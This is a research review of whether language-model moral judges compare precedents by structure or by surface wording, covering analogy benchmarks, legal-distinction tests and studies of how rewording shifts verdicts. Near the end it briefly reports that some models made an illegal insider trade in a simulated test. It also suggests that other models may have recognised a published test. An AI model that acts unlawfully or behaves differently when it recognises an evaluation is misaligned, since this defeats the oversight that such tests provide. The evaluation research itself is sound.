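A better version compares embeddings, which are vectors that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It could connect "messages" with "texts", which have little spelling in common. But embeddings may still reflect a text's topic more than the point at issue. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compared training on maths problems that shared a topic with the test problems against training on problems that shared a solution method. The same-topic problems were more similar to the test problems, both by embeddings (0.739 against 0.705) and by word overlap weighted towards rare words. Training on the same-method problems still helped more,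 so resemblance can't explain the advantage. If a moral judge's verdicts likewise followed the precedent with the lower similarity score, that would be persuasive evidence that resemblance wasn't driving them.

How closely do language models behave like such a rule? Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, gave three models and a nearest-neighbour rule the same examples on six text-classification tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

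$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If a judge and the rule agree on 80% of cases and each gives the verdict "wrong" in half of all cases, chance would produce 50% agreement, so kappa is 0.6.

Given ten examples, GPT-4o-mini agreed closely with the rule when sorting news articles (kappa 0.87). On the AuTexTification task, the two had almost the same accuracy, 58% and 59%, but agreed only slightly more often than chance (kappa 0.09). On film reviews, the model was 92% accurate and the rule 72%. Agreement was generally higher on tasks where people rated the examples as more relevant to the new text. When the examples were poor, the model seemed to rely on what it had learned in training. Narnoli and Surdeanu note that the link between relevance and agreement is a correlation across only a few tasks and models,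 and that they haven't shown that relevance causes agreement.

High agreement with a baseline that matches wording doesn't prove that a judge compares words. Suppose the baseline adopts P1's verdict whenever a case looks like P1. The judge with the invented rates agrees with it on 95% of near analogies, 60% of cases like A, 45% of far analogies and 80% of unrelated cases, which averages 70%. It also agrees 67.5% of the time with a rule that uses only the relevant features. On near analogies alone, it would agree with both rules 95% of the time, so only cases where the two rules conflict can separate them.

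Even there, a judge can match the baseline for other reasons. It might infer the class "medical" and ignore the exact words, as the circuit that Gao and Gao traced could do, or it might answer from a prior view that nurses need written authorisation. Disagreement with the baseline doesn't prove analogy either, because a judge that ignores the precedents and answers from its prior views will sometimes disagree too.

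### Faults in the test itself

The mix of verdicts among the examples in a prompt can produce what looks like an effect of similar wording. The judge that Ahmad and colleagues tested became too lenient when most of the examples had "yes" verdicts. On one dataset, it wrongly accepted 66 of 200 answers and wrongly rejected 7, whereas with mostly "no" examples it wrongly accepted 33 and wrongly rejected 30. They suggest that the judge already leans towards acceptance, so "yes" examples strengthen that lean and "no" examples only cancel it. They didn't record the probabilities that would confirm this.

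If a researcher tests the cases that look familiar with mostly "wrong" precedents and the others with mostly "acceptable" ones, any general shift towards "wrong" will appear as a surface effect. If all four cells use the same mix, a uniform shift cancels out of both effects, provided that no rate is already close to 0 or 1. A prompt with one precedent is always one-sided, so the researcher should run the design with precedents of each verdict and average the results. Balancing the labels doesn't make a judge reliable, however. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, kappa between judge and human annotators never rose above 0.36, even with balanced examples.

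Rewording a case can accidentally change its moral content. If a paraphrase replaces "at the patient's request" with "while the patient slept", the verdict should change. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) had a language model add irrelevant details to short stories and kept a new version only if a dictionary of moral vocabulary showed a lower proportion of moral words than the original. This is a partial safeguard, because "while the patient slept" might pass the check. People who haven't seen the judge's verdicts should confirm that each new version preserves every feature on the researcher's list.

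Poor scores can also come from flaws in the test. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that ambiguous questions and scoring guides that omit valid considerations explain some of the low marks in earlier work. It finds models at least as good as experts at identifying and weighing moral considerations. Tests can also be too easy. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises tests whose scenarios already highlight the morally relevant features, as A does with "at the patient's request". In a realistic file, the request might appear once, in the middle of a page about appointments and parking.

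Finally, the test cases may have been in the judge's training data. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that models have probably been trained on many discussions of runaway trolleys and overcrowded lifeboats, so it uses newer dilemmas. Those can also enter training data once they are published. The control without precedents helps detect memorisation, because a judge that has memorised the answer will give it with or without P1.

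### The facsimile problem

A judge might pass all these tests just by learning what good moral analysis looks like. Haas and colleagues, a group that includes Google DeepMind researchers, discussed this danger in *Nature* in February 2026. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. The paper calls the danger the facsimile problem, which Libert and colleagues summarise as the possibility that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

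According to UAB Reporter (2026), the magazine of a co-author's university, the group proposes adversarial questions that models haven't seen and whose expected answers are hard to guess. One involves artificial insemination and unusual family relationships, which could presumably lead a model to invoke a familiar taboo that may not apply. The group also wants evaluators to repeat each scenario in different formats, since models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. It also recommends varying both morally relevant and morally irrelevant details in each question. If the question is about lying to a spouse, for example, it matters morally whether the lie was told to arrange a surprise party, but not which day it was told.

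An adversarial case for P1 to P4 might read: "A nurse opens a patient's medical record with permission from the patient's brother, who has no right to give it." A judge that has learned to clear any case containing the word "permission" will clear this nurse. Haas and colleagues concede that clever questions cannot solve the remaining problem of moral norms differing between cultures. They suggest separate evaluations for different cultures.

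In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 evaluations and concluded that they put too much weight on correct verdicts and too little on the quality of the reasoning. A test can ask the judge to explain its verdict, but the explanation can also be an imitation of moral reasoning. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that nearly all their answers used the language of high moral principle, regardless of model size or prompt. Some models gave justifications that didn't fit the actions they chose. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and proposes testing for it with pairs of dilemmas in which the more impressive-sounding answer supports the wrong action.

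### Can behaviour alone show that a judge reasons?

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that outputs alone can't show that a model has a capacity, because very different systems can produce the same outputs. It recommends building simple systems that match a model's results, to show that the results don't require the capacity. For example, if the word-overlap rule scored as well as the judge on a test, that test would be no evidence of analogy. The argument is weaker when nobody can build a simple system that passes, and the four cells, rewritings and minimal pairs are meant to make such a system hard to build.

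Other researchers think well-chosen behavioural tests can be informative. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces average accuracy with conditions that any system with the relevant competence must meet, such as handling elementary comparisons of order. Libert and colleagues also measure moral competence from behaviour alone. One of their conditions is that verdicts stay the same when only the wording changes, but paraphrasing changed one model's verdict rate by up to 99 percentage points.

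*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that an isolated failure rarely rules out a capacity either, because something else about the task may have interfered. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that can't answer in the required format but assigns higher probability to the right completion. It also warns against unequal comparisons, in which people get instructions and practice and the model gets neither. A researcher who sees a judge fail on A should therefore check the probabilities of "wrong" and "acceptable" and try another answer format before concluding that the judge can't recognise consent.

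Part of the dispute is about the word "reasoning". *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) holds that the standard definitions don't fit the computations inside these models, while *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) counts what they do as a kind of reasoning. A developer can leave that question open but still needs to know whether a judge that handles the test cases correctly will do the same with cases nobody has written yet. The disagreement has practical consequences for that prediction.

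Libert and colleagues describe two explanations for verdicts that change with wording, and their results fit both. The model may have a stable policy that wording partly obscures, in which case further training could help. Or the model may have no stable policy, and the wording may help determine the verdict, in which case developers can only restrict how they use the model. Experiments on the model's internal activity might distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could copy the activity associated with consent from one version of case A into another, do the same with the activity associated with the hospital, and see which changes the verdict. Gao and Gao, and Liga and colleagues, used this kind of copying on simpler tasks, in models much smaller than those a developer would choose as a judge.

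## Do language models compare cases by structure or by surface?

Most tests of this question use short stories or legal cases, not moral precedents. In 2023, even the strongest models usually chose a story that resembled the original on the surface over one that shared only its structure. The best models now do much better, although small ones still do poorly. With legal cases, models easily find the differences between two cases but often fail to identify which ones matter.

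### When the right story looks different

ARN, Sourati and colleagues' test of near and far analogies, has 1,096 items. Each item contains a query story and two candidates, and the model has to pick the one analogous to the query. The stories come from a collection of short narratives that crowdworkers wrote to illustrate proverbs. Two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb, such as "no pain, no gain".

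To measure surface resemblance, the team had GPT-3.5 list the characters, relationships, actions, goals and locations in each story, then compared the lists with an embedding model. A wrong candidate counted as a look-alike if it resembled the query on at least three of these five. For a far analogy, the team looked at stories with the same proverb as the query and chose the one whose text was least similar to it. GPT-3.5 drafted the near analogies, and the researchers edited them.

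| Right answer | Wrong answer | People | Average of methods | GPT-4 | Text similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near analogy | Looks different | 98.6% | 76.9% | 94.0% | 84.3% |
| Near analogy | Looks alike | 97.2% | 73.2% | 92.5% | 71.5% |
| Far analogy | Looks different | 96.8% | 45.3% | 57.1% | 12.6% |
| Far analogy | Looks alike | 91.4% | 33.9% | 29.1% | 1.0% |

When a far analogy competed with a look-alike, GPT-4 chose the look-alike about 71% of the time. A model that was confused by the stories and guessed would have chosen it about 50% of the time, so surface resemblance misled GPT-4. The average accuracy of 33.9% includes the text-similarity method, which picks the candidate whose embedding is closer to the query's. Without it, the average is 36.9%, still well below chance.

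People did far better, but their scores come from two research assistants who answered 120 items, 30 for each row of the table.

UnifiedQA-11B, an older and smaller model, scored 74.6% on far analogies when the wrong candidate looked like the query, but only 54.8% when neither candidate did. Sourati and colleagues note that a model could do well against look-alikes by picking the less similar story, without recognizing the analogy. They think it unlikely that their models learned to do this, since each experiment ran separately. Still, a good score against look-alikes is weak evidence of analogical reasoning unless the model also does well in the other conditions.

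Shared actions misled GPT-4 more than shared characters, relationships, goals or places did. This is a concern for precedents because the action is usually the most prominent part of a moral case. In both P1 and case A, for example, a nurse opens a medical record.

With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gained almost 10 percentage points on far analogies but got worse on near ones, while GPT-4 changed only slightly. The examples may have made the weaker models rely less on surface resemblance without making them better at recognising structure.

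ARN's definition of analogy is also too loose for moral judgment. A burglar who practises on locks for months before a successful robbery and a runner who trains for months before a marathon both illustrate "no pain, no gain", but nobody would use the verdict on one to judge the other. A model could therefore do well on ARN and still misapply precedents.

### Older stories and newer models

An earlier result had looked more encouraging. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) tested GPT-3 on stories that Gentner and others had written for experiments on people. Each source story came with two candidate matches. Both contained events like those in the source, but only one had the same causal relations between the events. GPT-3 and human participants both tended to choose that one.

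This is compatible with ARN's results. The two candidates' individual events matched the source equally well, so a model could choose the causal match without losing any of that similarity. In ARN's hardest items, it had to reject the candidate that resembled the source on the surface. A model may use structure when the candidates are equally similar on the surface and still follow the surface when the two conflict, as they do in case A.

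According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 solved 16 of 18 story-analogy problems when the right answer came first but only 11 when it came second, so at least five of its answers depended on the order. The paper also notes that in many problems the right answer matched the source story sentence by sentence more closely than the wrong one did, so a model could solve some of them by comparing sentences. The stories had probably also appeared in the models' training data.

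Another early test used multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would have scored 25%. *StoryAnalogy* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reported that ChatGPT answered about 30% of the questions correctly, while people answered more than 85% correctly.

The best models have since improved a great deal. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, found ARN's two-candidate format "trivially solvable" in preliminary experiments. They made it harder by giving models 20 candidates to score from 0 to 10, some analogous to the query and some not. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the analogous story above the non-analogous one in about 89% of pairs. Two small Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, did so in 49% and 45% of pairs, no better than chance.

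The 89% figure pools easy and hard pairs, so it isn't directly comparable to GPT-4's 29.1%. But if a quarter of the pairs set a far analogy against a look-alike, GPT-5.2 would have ordered about 57% of those correctly even if all its errors were among them. If such pairs were much rarer, its performance on them could be worse.

Small models also had trouble in two-candidate tests. In *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B lists of events taken from the ARN stories. The models picked the far analogy 41% to 52% of the time, depending on the model and prompt.

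The team also tried a program based on Gentner's theory. It pairs the events of one story with those of another, scores each pairing by text similarity, and chooses the candidate with the best overall match. Its accuracy on far analogies was very poor, at 24% with Qwen's events and 20% with Llama's. But when the language model first replaced each event with a more general description, such as "tasks workload" for "Johnny had too many projects", accuracy rose to 46% for both.

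The program evidently gained little from lining up events while it was still comparing their wording. A judge that compares P1 with the house-sitter who reads a diary has a similar problem, because it has to describe both "opens a medical record" and "reads a diary" as looking at private information without permission. If it describes either one wrongly, careful comparison afterwards won't help much.

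Far analogies remain difficult for models in some other settings. *ARCANA* (2026) tests whether models can connect real-world concepts or physical phenomena with puzzles made of abstract symbols, and finds that they do substantially worse than people. But moral cases are stories about familiar human situations, so the recent ARN results are probably a better guide to how a strong judge would handle them.

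### Which differences matter?

Recognising that two stories are alike is only part of using a precedent. A judge must also decide whether the remaining differences are serious enough to set the precedent aside. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the trade-secret factors from CATO. They generated pairs of cases by computer, each case having four factors, and a program worked out the right answers from their formal definitions. There were 253 test items for each of three tasks:

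- **Finding distinctions:** list every difference that weakens the case for following the precedent.
- **Judging a distinction's role:** decide whether an advocate could emphasise or downplay one given distinction.
- **Finding significant distinctions:** list every distinction that an advocate could emphasise and could not downplay.

The table shows the share of answers that were completely correct.

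| Model | Finding distinctions | Judging a role | Finding significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |

A version of Qwen3 that did not reason before answering also found every distinction, but scored 30.0% on roles and 0% on significant distinctions.

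The scoring is strict, because an answer that names three of four significant distinctions counts as wrong. Small errors could therefore add up. In one pair that the paper examines, there are four distinctions. If GPT-5 judged each one correctly 92.1% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all four right in

$$0.921^4\approx 0.72$$

or 72% of such pairs. It actually got 23.3% of the items right. The same calculation for the reasoning version of Qwen3 gives 38%, close to its actual 34.0%. So accumulated errors may explain most of Qwen3's low score but not GPT-5's. GPT-5 seems to have had trouble keeping track of several distinctions at once, unless the cases in the last task were harder.

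For example, gpt-oss-120b mistakenly called the defendant's identical product a significant distinction because it found nothing in the precedent that supported the same legal issue. But the model had missed one link in the diagram. The precedent also involved invasive techniques for obtaining information, which supported that issue through an intermediate concern.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models tended to reason at greater length when they were wrong. GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens on its wrong answers about a distinction's role and 3,081 on its right ones, though Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly more tokens on its right answers. Zhang and colleagues interpret the longer reasoning as a sign of inefficiency, but harder questions could produce both longer reasoning and more errors.

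These results are evidence that an AI moral judge would weigh differences poorly, but not that it would follow surface features. The prompt listed every factor and labelled the side each one favoured, so it contained no surface details like the nurse's job title or the verb "opens". To find the distinctions, the model only had to compare two short lists. A judge that reads P1 has to write those lists itself, and the perfect scores on the easiest task don't measure how well it would do that.

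The hardest task also demands more than a moral judge usually needs. To set P1 aside in case A, the judge only has to notice that the patient asked the nurse to open the record, not find every other significant difference. On the other hand, ordinary stories don't come with a diagram of how each fact bears on each concern. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may seem to reason well about familiar legal stories because they are adapting answers they have seen before.

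### Similar passages or structured questions?

*Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) compared two ways of giving a model legal guidance, in an experiment using 13 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of assembly. Models read a summary of the facts and predicted whether the Court had found a violation.

In one condition, a search program found passages in the Court's guide to the relevant law that resembled the summary and gave them to the model. In another, the program selected material from a network organised by the questions the Court asks: whether the right applies, whether the state interfered with it, whether the interference was justified, and what should follow. A third condition combined both sources in an outline of the decisive questions and relevant past decisions. The table shows the average for all seven model configurations,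 then the individual results for five of them.

| Model | No guidance | Similar passages | Structured questions | Combined outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven configurations | 73% | 80% | 87% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 100% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 77% | 62% | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 85% | 54% | 85% | 100% |
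| Gemini 3 Pro | 39% | 46% | 69% | 85% |

On average, structure helped more than similarity. But DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did best, or equal best, with similar passages. These were the only two models whose training data ended before the Court decided the cases, so they could not have memorised the outcomes. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort dropped from 11 correct cases to 7 when given similar passages. Engel and colleagues suggest that retrieved material can make up for weak reasoning but sometimes makes strong reasoning less accurate.

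Telling the models which questions the Court asks, without giving them any retrieved material, raised average accuracy by only 2 points, which could easily be chance. So the material supplied in the structured condition may have contributed as much to its success as the order of the questions.

Another complication is that GPT-5 prepared the combined outline for every model. Its training data may have included the Court's decisions, and its choice of "decisive" questions could have revealed something about the outcome, despite instructions not to assess it. With only 13 cases, if most were violations, a general shift towards finding a violation could also look like better reasoning.

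Similarity search also works somewhat differently here than it would in a collection of moral precedents. A passage in the Court's guide explains which facts matter, so finding the one that resembles a case may lead the model to the right rule. In a collection of precedents, the search would match case A to P1, which gives only a scene and a verdict.

### Will a model follow a precedent against its sympathies?

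In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed as an experiment for human judges. The case has four versions, which vary whether the defendant is portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision is consistent with precedent, so the researchers could measure the effect of each factor.

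Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had responded in the same way, whereas the 31 US federal judges in the original study responded more to the defendant's portrayal than to the precedent.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they prompted it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, or explicitly told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

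Later experiments gave similar results. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (University of Chicago Law School, 2026) reports a lecture in which Posner described a problem that required deciding which jurisdiction's law should apply. AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

GPT-4o was not distracted from the law by an appealing or unappealing defendant, which is reassuring. But the war-crimes experiment measured how far the model followed precedent, and didn't include a look-alike precedent that it should have rejected. A judge that follows precedent this firmly will reach the right verdict on another inquisitive nurse, but it will wrongly condemn the nurse in case A if it mistakes P1 for a precedent that governs that case.

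Posner and Saran also question whether ignoring sympathy is a virtue. They think experienced judges may depart from strict rules because they can tell when following them would be unjust. In a moral case, the facts that arouse sympathy may well be relevant. If a nurse opened a stranger's record because she feared the stranger was about to receive the wrong drug, her motive arouses sympathy and also counts in her favour.

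### How people compare cases

People also sometimes match cases by surface features, but their difficulty may arise at a different stage. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes retrieval, which is recalling a past case, from mapping, which is working out how that case corresponds to the new one. People generally find near analogies easier than far ones. The disputed early findings about people's reliance on surface features concern retrieval. The research assistants who took the ARN test had both stories in front of them, and chose the far analogy over a look-alike 91.4% of the time.

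Four precedents can all go in a judge's prompt, but a judge with ten thousand probably needs a search program to choose a few. Many such programs rank texts by embedding similarity. In ARN, that method chose the far analogy over a look-alike only 1.0% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem, because Sourati and colleagues used embeddings to pick far analogies that were unlike the query. But it shows how a strong judge could miss a precedent that it would have interpreted correctly. For the case of the house-sitter and the diary, the search program might return cases about houses and never send P1 to the judge.

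The verdict people want can also affect how similar two cases seem to them. In *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?* (2007), undergraduates and law students read a mock newspaper article that described a discrimination dispute and cited an earlier case as precedent. They were more likely to find the earlier case analogous if its outcome supported their policy views. The paper predicted that this bias would be clearest for moderately similar cases, where there is most room for disagreement.

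Schauer and Spellman argue that training shapes which similarities people perceive, but legal training did not appear to reduce the bias in this study. *Flexible Legal Similarity*, an Overcoming Bias post about the study, concludes that real judges see as much similarity between cases as their preferred outcome requires. That goes further than the evidence, since the participants were students who read a newspaper article and had no duty to decide the case.

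An AI judge might do something similar if it already has an opinion about the new case. For example, it could decide that the coach in case B did nothing seriously wrong, then find reasons why P2, in which a clerk gave a patient's record to a reporter, doesn't apply. A researcher could test for this by asking the judge how similar B is to P2, once with P2 labelled "wrong" and once with it labelled "acceptable". The facts are the same both times, so if the similarity rating changes with the label, P2's verdict is influencing the comparison.

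## Do models tell relevant changes from irrelevant ones in moral cases?

A judge's verdict on the nurse in case A might change with the wording even if its prompt contained no precedents. Several studies have measured this instability in models given only the case, and their results provide a baseline for measuring any errors that precedents add. But stability under rewording isn't enough, because the verdict should also change when something relevant changes.

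### Retelling the same dispute

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a conflict in their lives and ask strangers who was in the wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how firmly models judge such conflicts. The researchers had one model write eleven altered versions of each of 2,939 posts from early 2025, and four other models then gave 129,156 verdicts on these versions. The four models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

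Three versions each made one small edit: removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail such as the weather, or adding an irrelevant sentence. Two retold the whole story, one in the first person without the forum's vocabulary and the other in the third person. The other six added a short remark meant to shift the blame, such as that friends had taken the narrator's side. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and found the core conflict intact in all of them.

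The table shows how often the verdict differed from the model's usual verdict on the original post. The last column shows how often three runs on the original disagreed.

| Model | Small edits | Retelling | Added remarks | Three runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
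| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

On average, small edits changed verdicts about as often as the three runs disagreed, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat their effect as noise. This comparison slightly flatters the models, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one new run has to differ from the majority. Suppose a post has two plausible verdicts, which the model gives with probabilities $p$ and $q=1-p$. Three runs disagree with probability $3pq$, and a new run differs from the majority of three with probability $pq(1+4pq)$. The ratio is

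$$\frac{pq(1+4pq)}{3pq}=\frac{1+4pq}{3}$$

which lies between one third and two thirds. The 8.3% in the last column therefore corresponds to only 2.8 to 5.5% of verdicts changing by chance, and small edits added roughly 2 to 5 points to that.

Retelling the story in another voice clearly had a larger effect than the small edits. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after the small edits but changed after the retelling. This may be partly reasonable, since the way a person tells a story can be evidence about them, and a third-person version removes some of that evidence. The researchers also adapted the models' instructions to each format, which could explain some of the changes.

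One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him when his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", even though his actions were the same in both versions.

The models changed their verdicts much less often when somebody was clearly to blame. Verdicts against the other party changed 8.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% or 54.0% for verdicts that no one was at fault (the paper gives both figures).

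The layout of the prompt also mattered. On 100 unaltered posts, asking models for an explanation first, then a verdict, changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system message changed 22.5%. Models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts across such layouts. Adding precedents to a judge's prompt also changes the layout, which is another reason to use an unrelated precedent as a control.

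### Rewording an agent's situation

Libert and colleagues found much larger effects when models had to act. They tested nine models in three simulated jobs, each with a choice between two defensible options:

- **Chemical spill:** the agent can stop a leak at once or wait for the legal review that its instructions require.
- **Upsell:** the agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer or leave it out.
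- **Data policy:** the agent can answer a customer's question about data directly or only link to the policy, as its employer prefers.

Each scenario had five complete rewordings at each of five levels of stakes. In the upsell scenario, for instance, the extra cost rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. The models answered every combination 100 times. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone moved the rate of one choice by more than 50 percentage points at some level of stakes. The largest shift was 99 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 97 for GPT-5.4 and 46 for Mistral Large, the least affected model.

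Those are worst cases. The team's stability score takes all the levels into account. It starts with $\sigma_j^2$, the variance between rewordings at level $j$ after subtracting chance, and compares it with the largest variance possible:

$$S=1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{\sigma_j^2}{v_{\max}}}$$

$J$ is the number of levels. With five rewordings, $v_{\max}$ is 0.30, the variance when two rewordings always produce a given choice and the other three never do. A score of 1 means wording makes no difference.

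Suppose a judge reads five rewordings of case A at each of five levels, from the record of a sprained ankle to that of a psychiatric illness. At four levels it condemns the nurse equally often in every rewording. At the fifth it condemns her in 10% of runs on four rewordings and in 90% on the other one. The variance at that level is 0.128, of which chance explains 0.002 with 100 runs per rewording, leaving 0.126. The score is

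$$S=1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\times\frac{0.126}{0.30}}\approx 0.71$$

A judge can therefore have an 80-point spread at one level and still score 0.71. If all five levels were like the fifth, it would score 0.35.

Libert and colleagues also score decisiveness, which is low when a model makes each choice about half the time. Six of the nine models scored below 0.20 on the data-policy scenario, and the team concludes that the same prompt produced opposite choices about half the time. But the score averages over rewordings before it measures indecision:

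$$D=1-\frac{4}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\bar p_j(1-\bar p_j)$$

where $\bar p_j$ is the average rate at level $j$. If a judge always condemns the nurse in three rewordings and never in the other two, $\bar p_j$ is 0.6 and $D$ is 0.04, although each individual prompt gets the same answer every time. Some of the apparent coin-flipping may therefore be another effect of wording.

### Why 7.5% in one study and 99 points in the other?

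The 7.5% figure is an average over thousands of posts, while the 99-point figure is the worst result for one model at one level of one scenario. The amount of rewriting also differed. The small edits to the Reddit posts changed at most a sentence or so, while Libert and colleagues reworded everything. Complete retellings of the Reddit posts had an intermediate effect.

Libert and colleagues have some evidence that the amount of rewriting matters. In an earlier insider-trading scenario, they changed one type of wording at a time and measured the effect with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Among the four models that sometimes made the illegal trade, changing the manager's name or the traded stock gave values between 0.11 and 0.16, while rewording the sentences gave more than 0.53. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b never made the trade under any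 wording tested. They may consistently refuse insider trading, or they may have learned to recognise a published test.

How evenly balanced the dilemmas are probably matters too. Libert and colleagues chose dilemmas where both options were defensible. In the Reddit cases, more than half of the models' original verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the verdicts that rarely changed.

It is harder to tell how much depends on whether the model is acting or judging, and neither study isolated this. An agent has to weigh its employer's instructions against other people's interests, and rewording can make an instruction sound firmer or more optional. A future study could ask the same models to judge another agent's choice in the same scenario and compare the spreads.

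An AI judge that labels conduct has a task closer to the Reddit one, and case A is clear, so its verdict there should be fairly steady. But developers want precedents mainly for close cases, and for those the agent results are a serious warning.

### Changes that should matter

Contextual MoralChoice, the dataset in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, varies details of moral dilemmas that plausibly bear on the verdict. It has 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a common moral rule, with up to three variations of each. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The first variation adds that his death could prevent further crimes, the second describes the hostages' terrified screams, and the third makes the hostages your family.

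The study measures how much a variation changes the probability that a model breaks the rule. If a model kills the leader in 20% of runs on the original case and 30% on a variation, the shift is 10 percentage points. Nearly all of the 22 models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points. Models that at first strongly favoured the rule shifted about as much as the others.

A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts similar in size to the models', but people responded most to a personal relationship (12.2 points), then to vivid suffering (10.5), and least to explicit consequences (8.3). Consequences had the largest effect on most models.

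Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to changes as people did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the originals, and OpenHermes-2.5, a small open model, on only 35%. Yet OpenHermes's judgments shifted more like people's than GPT-4o-mini's did when the variation concerned consequences (a correlation of 0.52, against 0.40) or suffering (0.61, against 0.50). These correlations are rough because there were so few dilemmas, but they suggest that a developer can't assume a judge that does well on standard cases will handle distinctions as people would.

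A shift isn't necessarily correct, either. People disagree about whether it is acceptable to do more for family than for strangers, and a careful reader might already have inferred that killing a gang leader would prevent crimes. The study also didn't test irrelevant additions of equal length, so general sensitivity to wording could contribute to the shifts. It is unlikely to explain all of them, since random instability would not push nearly every model in the same direction.

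The agents that Libert and colleagues tested usually responded sensibly to rising stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upsell 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario showed substantial reversals as the stakes rose.

Some models did worse when a new fact settled the matter. In one version of the data-policy scenario, the legal team reported errors in the internal documents and the customer preferred to read the policy online. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still insisted on answering from the documents. This is close to missing a distinction, because the reason for openness in the original scenario no longer applied. Similarly, a judge could have a sound general view of medical privacy but fail to notice that a patient's request removes the privacy objection.

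### Finding the relevant facts in a cluttered story

Most test cases make such facts easy to notice. Kilov and colleagues point out that these cases omit background detail, use loaded verbs such as "steal", and end with an explicit dilemma. The team compared six models with people on 12 published cases of this kind, then on 12 new ones without loaded language and with irrelevant details added. In each experiment, nearly 600 assessors saw pairs of answers and chose the one that better identified the morally important features.

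The analysis gives each model a coefficient $\beta$ relative to the human answers. The probability that an assessor prefers the model's answer is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

Four of the six models did significantly better than non-philosophers on the published cases, but none did on the cluttered ones, where three did significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to -0.35, which means assessors would prefer its answer about 53% of the time on the published cases and 41% on the cluttered ones. Professional philosophers did no better than non-philosophers.

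The result is suggestive, but it rests on only 12 cases. The researchers also compared the best human answer to each case with each model's first answer, which favoured the humans in both experiments. Because the second set of cases was new, the models may have lost the benefit of familiarity as well as that of highlighting.

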